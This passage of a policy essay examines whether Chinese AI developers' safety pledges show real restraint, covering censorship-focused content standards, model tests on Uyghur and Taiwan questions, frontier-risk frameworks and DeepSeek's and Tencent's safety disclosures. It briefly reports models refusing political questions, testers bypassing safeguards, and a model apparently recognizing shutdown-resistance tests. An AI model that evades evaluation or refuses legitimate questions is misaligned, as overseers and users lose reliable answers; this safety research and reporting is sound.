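Colville's objection is more fundamental because it concerns what the companies promised rather than whether they will keep their word. In the Chinese government's AI standards, the word for safety and security, 安全, also covers the regime's political security. If the signatories meant the word in that sense, they could keep much of the December 2024 pledge without doing anything about the risks that worry American AI researchers.

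Colville, writing in the summer of 2025, thought Western researchers and developers had come to believe that China's views on AI safety were converging with their own. Singer had treated the pledge as evidence of this convergence. Colville compared the pledge with standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, had released in March 2025, to take effect on November 1. Developers must file a model with the CAC and pass its standards before they can legally launch it in China.

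The standards cover the whole process. Developers have to filter their training data and label it in a standard way to control what the finished model produces. They must also compile at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of content the model generates in every language it supports, and update the questions at least once a month. In the standards, red-teaming means putting these questions to the model, and the companies had promised red-teaming in the December pledge.

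The questions have to address 31 "main safety and security risks". Colville writes that some are in line with international standards, but violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity, promoting extremism and endangering national security, come at the top of the list. To find out what this means in practice, he looked at sample questions partly created by an organization that had a key role in drafting the standard. They test whether a model recognizes that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that talk of Taiwan's democratization undermines national unity, that academic research or public art can amount to extremism, and that negative foreign opinion of China can be a national security risk.

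The companies must have known all this when they signed. The standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, ten months before the pledge, and ten of the 17 signatories gave input. So did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan. Colville concludes that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the pledge means by "safety and security", which is an effort led by the Party that puts political security first.

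Colville then tested three models from companies that had signed the pledge or helped draft the standards: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. He asked each of them, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The question is harmless by Western standards, but the sample questions treat Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programs and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some programs and government initiatives, and praised official policy. When Colville asked Zhipu's model about democratization in Taiwan, it denied that any such process existed.

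The advocacy group Human Rights in China has since found the same pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*Digital Rights Report*, 2026). The model would not evaluate Xi Jinping or explain what happened in Beijing on June 4, 1989, and it suggested changing the subject. When asked to evaluate Donald Trump, it gave a direct and detailed answer.

These tests are small, and neither Colville nor HRIC reports asking an American model the same questions. A comparison might have narrowed the contrast a little. HRIC also cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which tested ten leading models, some from outside China. Overall, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about more permissive ones. Still, there is little doubt that Chinese companies train their models to follow the Party's line. The tests don't show whether the same companies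 also check their models for help with biological weapons, because nobody asked the models about that.

Colville's reading of the pledge is plausible for red-teaming, where the pledge and the standards use the same term and a company could satisfy both with one bank of questions. It is less plausible for other parts of the pledge. Encrypting users' data and staging mock attacks on servers have little to do with socialist values, and the December pledge also asked companies to look for "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. Ten signatories helped with the standards, but this is weak evidence of their own beliefs, since companies everywhere try to influence rules that will bind them.

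His argument also doesn't apply to the Seoul commitments, because the meaning of their clauses about thresholds and stopping doesn't depend on the Chinese word for safety. A critic can doubt that Zhipu will keep the commitments, but would find it hard to argue that Zhipu understood them as a promise about Taiwan.

### Evidence of a wider concern

Colville names Sheehan and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as holding the view he criticizes. Sheehan argues that Chinese policy documents define AI safety so loosely that the term has begun to include international concerns, especially existential risks. Clark wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

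Clark holds this view even though his company, Anthropic, has often made the competition argument. Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, asked the Senate to keep advanced chips out of China. So someone can believe that China shares their fears about AI and still want America to stay ahead. Anyone who believes both accepts the pledges as evidence of concern but thinks concern isn't enough, which is more defensible than ignoring the pledges.

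Sheehan's claim about policy documents is easier to check, because the CAC issues some of them. In September 2024, three months before the Chinese industry pledge, the standards committee TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework that covered frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that TC260 and another organization under the CAC released the framework's second edition in 2025. So the CAC, which ranks "core socialist values" first for chatbots, has also sponsored work on the dangers of advanced AI.

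Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month the regulator also drew attention to loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The framework has political weight but little legal force. Carnegie describes the 2025 edition as nonbinding, though it could preview later standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC has not rushed to write new binding rules since those on generative AI, and uses the yearly updates to keep its influence. The government has therefore addressed catastrophic risks in guidance, while developers must meet its content standards before they can launch a model.

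Chinese researchers have gone into more technical detail. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. For an accompanying report, the laboratory tested recent models for dangers that included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception of developers and self-replication. Some models had crossed yellow lines, but none had crossed a red one. The work resembles that of American safety researchers. But the laboratory is not one of the 17 signatories, and its red lines don't oblige DeepSeek or Alibaba to stop anything.

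The concern has since reached the top of the government. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" (失控) over AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the DigiChina forum that this was his first known mention of the risk for AI in particular. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", she writes, which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is more specific and probably refers to AI systems that go wrong. But she thinks it is still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way the international safety community does.

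People can take a risk seriously and still disagree about how much to do about it. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). It also tested code-writing models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. If official advisers think this way, Clark is right that the Chinese worry about the same risks, but they may rank them differently.

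### Whether one excludes the other

Political control and work on catastrophic risks are compatible. A developer can put questions about Tiananmen and questions about nerve agents in the same test bank. Both kinds of work also involve filtering the training data and attacking the model before its release. Colville cites the two scientists who worked on both the content standards and the international safety paper as evidence of what Chinese experts mean by safety, but they also show that the same people can do both kinds of work.

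The two kinds of work can still compete for staff and time, and the rules favor censorship. A model that fails the political tests can't legally launch in China, while a company that skips a test for help with bioweapons has at most broken a promise. A safety team short of time before a launch therefore has reason to run the political tests first. There is a hint of this in Lehane's letter, where he wrote that DeepSeek's models give instructions for crimes such as identity fraud more readily than others do. He was describing a competitor, so his claim calls for caution, but together with Colville's tests it suggests that DeepSeek had put more effort into questions about Uyghurs than into questions about fraud.

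Secrecy is a more serious conflict. The Seoul commitments rely on companies being open about risks and on outsiders reporting flaws, and censorship discourages both. HRIC describes how critical posts disappeared from WeChat in July 2026 after a dam in Guangxi failed, a year after an expensive safety upgrade. More than 26 people died in the flooding and storms. If a Chinese model caused an accident, officials might censor the news in the same way. They might deal with the fault privately, but foreigners relying on the company's promise would have trouble finding out.

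Colville's evidence is also a problem for some versions of the competition argument. Lehane complains that American companies must obey rules that Chinese ones escape, but a Chinese developer has to file its model with the regulator, pass the content standards and renew its test questions every month. These rules can delay or block a launch, which shows that the Chinese government is willing to hold back its own companies for something it cares about. But because the rules protect the Party and do little to protect Americans, they don't suggest that Chinese developers would match an American pause. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish.

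Colville is also concerned that authoritarian governments could use AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion. He cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts this among AI's catastrophic risks. The concern would remain even if safety work improved and every Chinese developer kept every promise, because a model that reliably does what its developer wants is safer in one sense but also more reliable as a tool for censorship. This objection supports the fourth premise of the competition argument, that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing.

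## Do those who count the pledges overstate them?

Some writers who count the pledges overstate them, but most claim less than their titles suggest. They usually cite the pledges to show that Chinese developers and officials know about the dangers of advanced AI and that talking to them might be worthwhile. Hardly any say outright that a Chinese company would slow down if American ones did. Writers overstate the evidence when they present awareness of the dangers as an answer to the argument that America cannot slow down because of China.

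### Singer's case for convergence

Singer made the fullest case for the Chinese industry pledge in January 2025, a month after the companies signed it and a week after DeepSeek released the model that alarmed Washington. He saw a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards among leading developers in the United States and China, including DeepSeek, although their governments had agreed on little beyond keeping humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

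He relied partly on the wording that the pledge shares with the Seoul commitments and partly on the signatories, since most of the companies that build powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two texts. He also thought the promises carried particular weight in China because CAICT, one of the pledge's backers, belongs to the industry ministry, and Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. AIIA pledges had come before binding rules in the past, so this one might too.

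Singer also argued that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's own vocabulary, before it joins the international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. If the December pledge fitted this pattern, its signatories might have been moving toward accepting the Seoul commitments, including the promise to stop.

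If Singer were right on every point, the premise that Chinese developers will not restrain themselves would be harder to defend, because the companies would be making much the same promises as their American rivals. A ministry would also be backing those promises, and a law might follow.

The shared wording is the weakest part of the case. Singer acknowledges that red lines are central only to the Seoul text. But he also writes that in both texts the companies promise red-teaming "to identify severe threats", and the red-teaming clause in the Chinese text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), doesn't mention severe threats. The phrases the two texts share are mostly about testing and disclosure, not about stopping.

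### The precedent of 2019

Singer's historical argument is more interesting because, if it is right, even a weak pledge could become the basis for a strong law. He writes that AIIA working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and created an "Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge". He says the recommendations became the foundation of China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and videos that an app shows each user.

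His Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2024) had already reconstructed those events in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, and his account supports about half of the claim. In early 2019 the CAC, China's internet regulator, asked the AIIA to set up a technical committee, led by CAICT, on AI and online content. The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose, and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also drew up technical requirements, which the AIIA was using by 2020 to certify news apps. The pledge did foreshadow the binding rules that followed at the end of 2021, which gave users the right to switch recommendations off and required companies to "actively transmit positive energy".

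Sheehan describes no pledge on deepfakes. The committee gathered information and worked on tools for detecting fakes, but it didn't start collecting examples of the technology from companies until January 2020. The CAC had already acted in November 2019, when it banned the use of deep learning to spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on fabricated video and audio, probably in response to a public outcry over a face-swapping app. A month later it issued binding rules on online content that also covered recommendation systems. These first rules were crude, and the CAC replaced them with fuller ones in 2021 and 2022.

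Even for recommendation algorithms, the pledge probably did not start the process. Party newspapers had attacked ByteDance's news app Toutiao since late 2016 for letting software decide what people read, and the CAC had punished the company for it before the committee existed. Other parts of the 2021 rules came from outsiders. A magazine exposé about delivery drivers who ran red lights to meet an algorithm's deadlines led to a clause on workers' rights, and the competition authority probably added the clause on monopolies. Sheehan concludes that the committee let the CAC learn about the technology and try out ideas while giving outsiders a preview of coming rules, which is a more modest role than laying the rules' foundation.

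It is also unclear which pledge Singer means. In May 2019 the AIIA released a draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline, which New America's *Translation* (2019) gives in full. Its name is closer to the one Singer uses, but it is a general statement of ethics that doesn't mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes. It does include a promise much closer to today's worries, that humans should be able to take over an AI system promptly "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control". Seven years later, the government's main document on that risk is still nonbinding guidance. According to Thorbecke, officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI, so a binding rule may yet come.

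The precedent therefore shows that an AIIA pledge can foreshadow a law when the regulator already wants one. In 2019 the CAC commissioned the work and then wrote the rules itself, whereas the backing Singer cites for the 2024 pledge came from the industry ministry. In Singer's favor, Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the 2019 committee, also heads the safety and security committee that the AIIA set up in 2023. But the AIIA has issued several pledges, including one on the safety of AI agents that 13 companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Judging them all by the one that a regulation followed will overstate the chance that the next leads to regulation.

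### What the ministry's backing adds

Singer is right that the Chinese state can enforce a vague promise. In April 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. ByteDance's founder, who had said that his company shouldn't push values on its users, apologized and promised to align its algorithms with national values. The 2021 clause on delivery workers was also vague, but an engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, although drivers' conditions seem to have remained grueling. The loose wording of the December pledge therefore doesn't prove that companies will ignore it.

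But in both cases a regulator used its power over companies. CAICT is a think tank, and to follow up on the pledge it has mainly asked companies what they do and published summaries of their answers. Sheehan notes that the certificates CAICT and the AIIA award help companies sell AI products to the government, so a company might join their projects for commercial reasons. Nesta records that the same ministry had already backed the 2019 joint pledge, which CAICT drafted. The ministry's support hasn't yet turned the promise about loss of control into a legal duty.

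State backing also weakens the case for a consensus among developers. If the companies signed because a ministry's think tank presented them with a text, the 17 signatures may reflect one decision made in Beijing rather than 17 separate judgments about risk. Moonshot and StepFun did not sign, so signing wasn't compulsory for every leading developer. Still, the more Singer relies on the ministry's backing, the less we can infer from the signatures about what DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own managers think.

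Obedience might be enough for the competition argument, since a company that slows down under orders has still slowed down. But whether companies slow down then depends on what Beijing wants, and a ministry that can hold them to a safety promise can also tell them to speed up. So far Beijing has mostly wanted growth. At the end of July 2026, after more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to help pace the industry, Hajdari (2026) found in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that Beijing had "so far shown no sign of wanting to" slow down.

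### After Paris

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks alongside Western ones. MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but the other 14 companies that had signed only the Chinese pledge, including DeepSeek, did not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025, none of them Chinese.

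The low number of signatures may not show special reluctance in China, since only two companies from other countries had joined after Seoul. Contrary to what the competition argument would predict, China signed the Paris summit's final statement while the United States and Britain declined, although Concordia AI notes that the statement mainly promoted AI development.

Even so, given this result, the Chinese pledge seems to have been a substitute for the Seoul commitments for most of its signatories, rather than a step toward them. It let companies show customers and officials at home that they took safety seriously without promising to abandon a model.

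By June 2025, Singer was more cautious. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how CnAISDA, the network behind the revised pledge, came about. It describes the December pledge as an example of an international idea being adopted in China because it suited China's own interests, and as a victory for a small group of Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophe. One of them, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

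But the three thought the Party might be supporting CnAISDA more to gain a place in international discussions than out of worry about AI. They noticed that "safety" comes before "development" in the network's English name and after it in the Chinese one. They wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether CAICT and the AIIA could use the December pledge to bring Chinese and foreign standards together.

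In October, Elmgren and the same two colleagues were blunter, describing frontier AI safety in China as "a secondary priority" behind AI development and economic growth. They found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance was patchy worldwide. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Elmgren and colleagues warned readers not to mistake recent progress for a high absolute level of concern or action.

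They still thought that the Chinese pledge closely mirrored the Seoul commitments, but they had stopped treating the similar wording as the main evidence. They now wrote that a "key indicator" of Chinese concern would be whether developers complied. That is a better test than the one Singer had used in January. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader test, had given a failing grade to DeepSeek, Singer's leading example, as well as to the American company xAI and the European company Mistral.

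### What other advocates infer

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, has argued for years that Americans underestimate Chinese concern about AI. In May 2024, less than two weeks before Zhipu signed at Seoul, he and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng appeared on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). According to its introduction, Chinese officials and researchers are well aware of the risks and are working on them, and international coordination is "therefore quite possible". That is reasonable as a claim about what is possible. Governments have to believe in a danger before they will bargain over it, but two governments can both see a danger and still race.

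In his Time article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse (2025) attacks the competition argument more directly. He imagines an American saying that America needn't care about AI safety because China doesn't, and calls this logic flawed and dangerous. His main evidence is what the Chinese state has done. A Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented" risks, and the national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics. Regulators require safety assessments before a generative AI product launches and have removed more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. China also issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

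This is stronger evidence than a voluntary pledge, because the state is spending effort and blocking products. Some of it is about political control, though. Singer and colleagues describe the assessments required by the 2023 rules on generative AI as focused mainly on politically sensitive content, and a product can break Chinese rules without endangering anyone. Tse also quotes Ding Xuexiang, China's top technology official, who said at Davos in January 2025 that without a working brake "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence", and takes this to mean that Chinese leaders regard safety as a prerequisite for speed. He is probably right, but supporters of the competition argument would expect China to pursue safety in order to go faster. Tse makes a stronger point when he calls the lapse in official talks between the two countries since May 2024 a missed opportunity.

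His organization, Concordia AI, does count the pledge, but carefully. It called the pledge the "strongest collective position yet" on AI safety by Chinese industry, while noting that nothing in it was binding. It took CAICT's request for progress reports as a sign of serious intentions, but four months later described the resulting disclosures as relatively generic. According to the notes to a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse lists shared red lines among the ways the two countries could cooperate. This suggests that he doesn't think the existing pledges have settled them.

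Other writers go further and deny that China is in the race at all. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubt that such AI is imminent. Beijing wants AI in factories and services, and it hasn't started anything like a Manhattan Project. The race, in their view, is between American companies, which use fear of China to fight regulation. They conclude that there is "far more scope for cooperation than is often understood", and they base this on government policy, not on the company pledges.

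The essay's argument mostly bears on the third premise of the competition argument, that the lead would pass to China. If nobody in China is trying to win, an American pause is less risky. But if China's leaders don't want to win, they aren't showing restraint, and they may change their minds when winning looks closer. The essay also gives more evidence about the state than about companies. Zhipu's chief executive was already talking about artificial general intelligence when he signed at Seoul, and since the essay appeared his company has come within about six months of an OpenAI model.

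Thorbecke comes closest to claiming that Chinese safety work refutes the competition argument. Her December 2026 column doesn't mention the 2024 pledges, and her examples are better evidence than signatures because they are things companies and researchers have done. She introduces the remark about "punching holes" in the but-China argument with a study by a Shanghai laboratory tied to Fudan University. Its researchers tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of a loss of human control were already appearing and could be measured.

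The study shows that Chinese researchers take loss of control seriously enough to look for it, but not that any developer stopped because of it. Developers had already published the weights of all five models, so if the findings are right, they had released systems with early signs of the danger and could no longer take them back. A supporter of the competition argument could use the study as easily as Thorbecke does. She is more careful elsewhere in the column, where she answers "Probably not" to the question of whether the recent trend will be enough.

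Chinese state media have also used the pledge. In February 2026, China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had highlighted the 17 companies' commitments along with China's governance framework. The mention shows that the pledge exists and that experts abroad know of it, but a reader could easily mistake it for a favorable judgment of what the companies have done since.

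### Talks and restraint

The pledges are most useful as a starting point for talks. Each signatory has promised to name a leader responsible for safety, so in an emergency an American company would at least know what kind of person to ask for. Each has also promised to set risk baselines, and a negotiator could ask what they are. Americans could make both requests without assuming that the signatories are sincere.

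Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a September column, sets a similarly low bar for official talks. She thinks trust is unrealistic, but that each side could learn enough about the other's fears, and how it is addressing them, to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. In her view, Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but doubt that "AI safety" means anything more than holding China back. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster has warned that the talks could become another attempt at containment. An American who cites the pledges only to demand more from China would confirm that suspicion.

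The talks have produced little so far. The two governments launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, and Trump and Xi discussed AI again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in the autumn. Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, which Thorbecke calls the lowest imaginable bar. She doesn't credit the company pledges with any of this, and it would be hard to show that they helped.

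The pledges are much weaker as evidence of restraint, because the companies made no promise about how fast they would develop AI. Ding came closer to such a promise in the same Davos speech, when he called unchecked competition over AI a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected danger, and said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". Concordia AI points out that officials rarely use the term and that, in finance, its use has tended to come with concrete government action. Ding's statement addresses the second premise of the competition argument more directly than anything the 17 companies signed, but he didn't say what would count as reckless, and within weeks his government was urging the whole economy to adopt AI faster.

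## Have the Chinese signatories published what they promised?

Most of the Chinese signatories have not published what they promised, though two have published a good deal since November 2026. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, promised to publish a safety framework. By the end of 2025, specialists had found none from MiniMax or 01.AI and disagreed about whether Zhipu had one. Tencent and DeepSeek have published the most detailed documents, but they signed only the Chinese industry pledge and never promised a framework.

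### The missing frameworks

Zhipu signed in May 2024 and had almost nine months to write its framework before the Paris summit opened in February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit, so nobody could reasonably have expected them to meet the deadline. Eight months later, in October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments. METR's survey of published frameworks that December covered twelve companies, none of them Chinese.

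By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table lists Zhipu as having published a framework. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding, because a company can publish a framework and still fall short of its commitments, for instance by leaving out risk thresholds. The table is harder to reconcile with METR's survey, though Zhipu may have published a document that the institute accepted as a framework and METR did not. If specialists can't agree on whether a document counts as a framework, it won't do much to help an American official learn at what point Zhipu would stop developing a model.

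These findings are about a year old, and any of the three companies may have published a framework since. The more recent evidence concerns individual models. In her December 2026 column, Thorbecke credits Zhipu with security reviews before it released the weights of GLM 5.3, but she doesn't mention a framework. Her examples of Chinese companies getting more serious about safety don't include MiniMax or 01.AI. Whether 01.AI has published a framework matters less, because SemiAnalysis doesn't count it among the nine leading Chinese developers.

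The companies had Chinese examples to copy. CnAISDA, the network behind the revised Chinese pledge, began work on the sidelines of the Paris summit, and its founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Five months later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework of red and yellow lines. The laboratory had made no pledge at Seoul, but this was the kind of document that Zhipu had promised there. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI safety institute.

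Writing a framework is easier than abandoning a finished model, so if Zhipu was slow to write one, outsiders have less reason to expect it to abandon a model. Bad faith could explain the delay, but it seems likelier that the document was a low priority for a young company that was about to go public and had nobody pressing it. A company that meant to ignore its framework could have published a vague one on time and taken the credit.

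### What the companies reported in July 2025

The Chinese industry pledge doesn't require a framework, but CAICT, the think tank that drafted it, asked the signatories to report on their progress. In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other major signatories disclosed how they had carried out their commitments. Concordia AI found the disclosures relatively generic.

CAICT asked the companies about their safety teams and test datasets. A company can answer such questions truthfully without revealing whether any of its models failed a test, or what happened after a failure. The answers were also self-reported, and none of the pledge's six commitments provides for an outside check.

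The disclosures help with the dispute about DeepSeek's absence from the framework that CnAISDA's members released that same month. The reader who objected to Elmgren and colleagues' account replied that companies hadn't yet signed the framework because it was a plan for future work, and that it came right after DeepSeek and the others had reported on the first round.

A company backing away from the pledge would probably not have reported at that point on how it was keeping it. DeepSeek's absence more likely means that nobody had yet asked companies to sign the new text than that DeepSeek had refused.

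### Counting the published results

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis published its own review of 857 models that the nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Its researchers could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's summary of a Reuters report. Only nine, or 1.1 percent, had a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result that the researchers could match to the specific model.

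Citing the count, Thorbecke writes that a published safety report "accompanied" 3.6 percent of the releases. "Accompanied" slightly overstates it, because 22 of the 31 results came out after the launch. When a model is open-weight, people have already downloaded it by the time a late result appears, so the result can serve only as a warning.

The very low publication rate depends partly on what counts as a release. The nine companies made 857 releases, or about 95 each, which is one every three weeks for nearly six years. No company builds a new flagship model that often, so the list must include many small versions and minor updates. A developer that tested its flagship thoroughly, published the results, and then released ten smaller versions without publishing any would score only 9 percent. Some of those smaller models may have needed little testing, and the flagship's results might be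 partly relevant to the rest.

The count also includes releases from the four years before the Chinese industry pledge, when the companies had not yet made this promise. But those early releases can't account for the result. Even if all 31 published results came after the pledge, the companies would have published results for at least half of their releases since then only if no more than 62 of the 857 releases came in that period. That is hard to believe of an industry that was growing so quickly. If half of the releases came after the pledge, the rate since then is at most 7 percent.

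SemiAnalysis acknowledges a larger gap in its evidence: companies could have tested their models privately. Many of the 813 releases with no published safety results probably went through some testing, much of it political, because of the Chinese internet regulator's content tests. Since the count covers only what companies published, it can't distinguish a company that tested for bioweapons risks without reporting it from one that never ran the test.

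The 813 releases can't all be counted as broken promises. Moonshot and StepFun, two of the nine developers, never signed either text. The other seven signed the Chinese pledge, but they didn't promise to publish each test result, and a general warning in a service agreement might satisfy the clause on openness. Most of the signatories could therefore argue that they kept their promises. But an American developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its Chinese rivals are doing, and it can't learn that from unpublished tests, however good they are.

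### Tencent's system card

SemiAnalysis's count ends in mid-September, just before the record began to improve. Tencent (2026) launched its Hy4 model on November 4 and said it would release the weights and system cards "in the coming days". The 81-page card includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the outside testers, the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI, worked with Tencent before the release.

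The Hy4 card is probably the best example of a signatory following the Chinese industry pledge. It covers both testing and openness about risks, and the use of outside testers goes beyond the pledge, which allows a company to use its own experts.

By SemiAnalysis's standard, the card may still have been late, because Tencent had already announced the model and was promoting its use in WorkBuddy, its office assistant. For an open model, though, the release of the weights matters more than the announcement, because published weights cannot be recalled. Tencent planned to publish the weights and the card within a few days of each other, so the public would not have had to wait long after the release for information about the risks.

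The launch announcement also shows how differently a company can interpret "testing". Tencent asked 213 financial professionals to judge Hy4 against rival models in a blind comparison on 579 tasks from their work, and reported that the model's rate of false statements had fallen from almost 13 percent to about 7 percent in internal tests. These tests fit the wording of the Chinese pledge quite well, because it prioritizes performance in fields such as finance. The results can help an investment analyst decide whether to use Hy4, but the tests don't measure whether a terrorist could use it.

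Readers need the system card for that. Tencent says that its safeguards concentrate on cybersecurity and biology, and that it trained Hy4 on data about defending computer systems. Its announcement gives loss of control less prominence, even though Tencent advertises there that Hy4 is entering "the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement", in which an AI system helps to develop better AI systems. Tencent's researchers had used Hy4 to improve the infrastructure for training smaller models with the same architecture.

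Amodei wants to slow down the use of AI to automate AI research in particular, while Tencent presented it as a selling point. A company can test its models carefully for bioweapons risks and still automate its research as fast as possible. But a supporter of the competition argument would expect Tencent to promote this use of AI, and publishing a longer system card wouldn't change that.

A system card also cannot replace a safety framework. The Hy4 card describes what the testers found, but readers would need a rule that Tencent had set beforehand to know what finding would have made the company keep the weights private.

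### The outside test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro

DeepSeek received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. The grade covers much more than either pledge, so it can't show whether the company kept a particular promise. It is still a useful starting point because DeepSeek has since published two things relevant to the grade.

One is an outside test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It came out in late November and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid for it, on terms that the two sides agreed in advance and that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to change or block the findings.

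Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, meaning filters around the model that catch dangerous requests or answers. Its testers also tried to get past the safeguards, and they compared the model's August version with its April version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI. Concordia AI concluded that V4 Pro was less dangerous than the strongest models in all five areas and much safer than its predecessor, but that determined attackers could still get around its safeguards, especially without the additional guardrails.

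This result calls for some caution because Concordia AI sells advice on AI safety, and its founder, Brian Tse, co-wrote the report. His case against American skeptics would have given him a motive to flatter DeepSeek. But the report doesn't read like flattery, and the American research group FAR.AI had found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier stress test, according to Stan.

The technical limits matter more. Concordia AI reports that on some common benchmarks, including one for resistance to shutdown, the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. A model that behaves differently when tested could look safer or more dangerous than it is. Concordia AI also tested the model through DeepSeek's API, as an ordinary customer would, so the results can't show what the model would do if someone downloaded the weights and retrained them to remove the safeguards.

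The assessment also appeared about three months after the version it examined, so it could inform DeepSeek's next release but not that one. The Chinese pledge includes testing before release, and DeepSeek may well have done its own. The outside report adds a result that DeepSeek didn't control, about a model people were already using. If other developers paid for tests on the same terms, SemiAnalysis's next count would be quite different.

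### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

The other document is closer to what Zhipu promised at Seoul. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing systemic risks, meaning risks of severe, large-scale harm. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account of how the policy works.

The policy covers the same dangers as Concordia AI's test, but groups them into four areas by combining chemical and biological risks. DeepSeek says the danger depends on a model's abilities, how it tends to behave, what resources it can use and where people deploy it. For example, a model that can deceive its users but shows no tendency to do so is a different problem from one that deceives them regularly.

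DeepSeek's policy also requires separate assessments for offering a model through its website and programming interface, where its own filters apply, and for publishing the weights, which come without those filters. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas with the service's filters switched off, because anyone who downloads the model could run it that way.

DeepSeek then places the model on one of three levels, based on how it compares with existing models. It does this separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model could be on the lowest level for chemistry and the highest for cyberattacks.

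| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models that companies offer only through controlled channels | Further analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, and approval by a committee |
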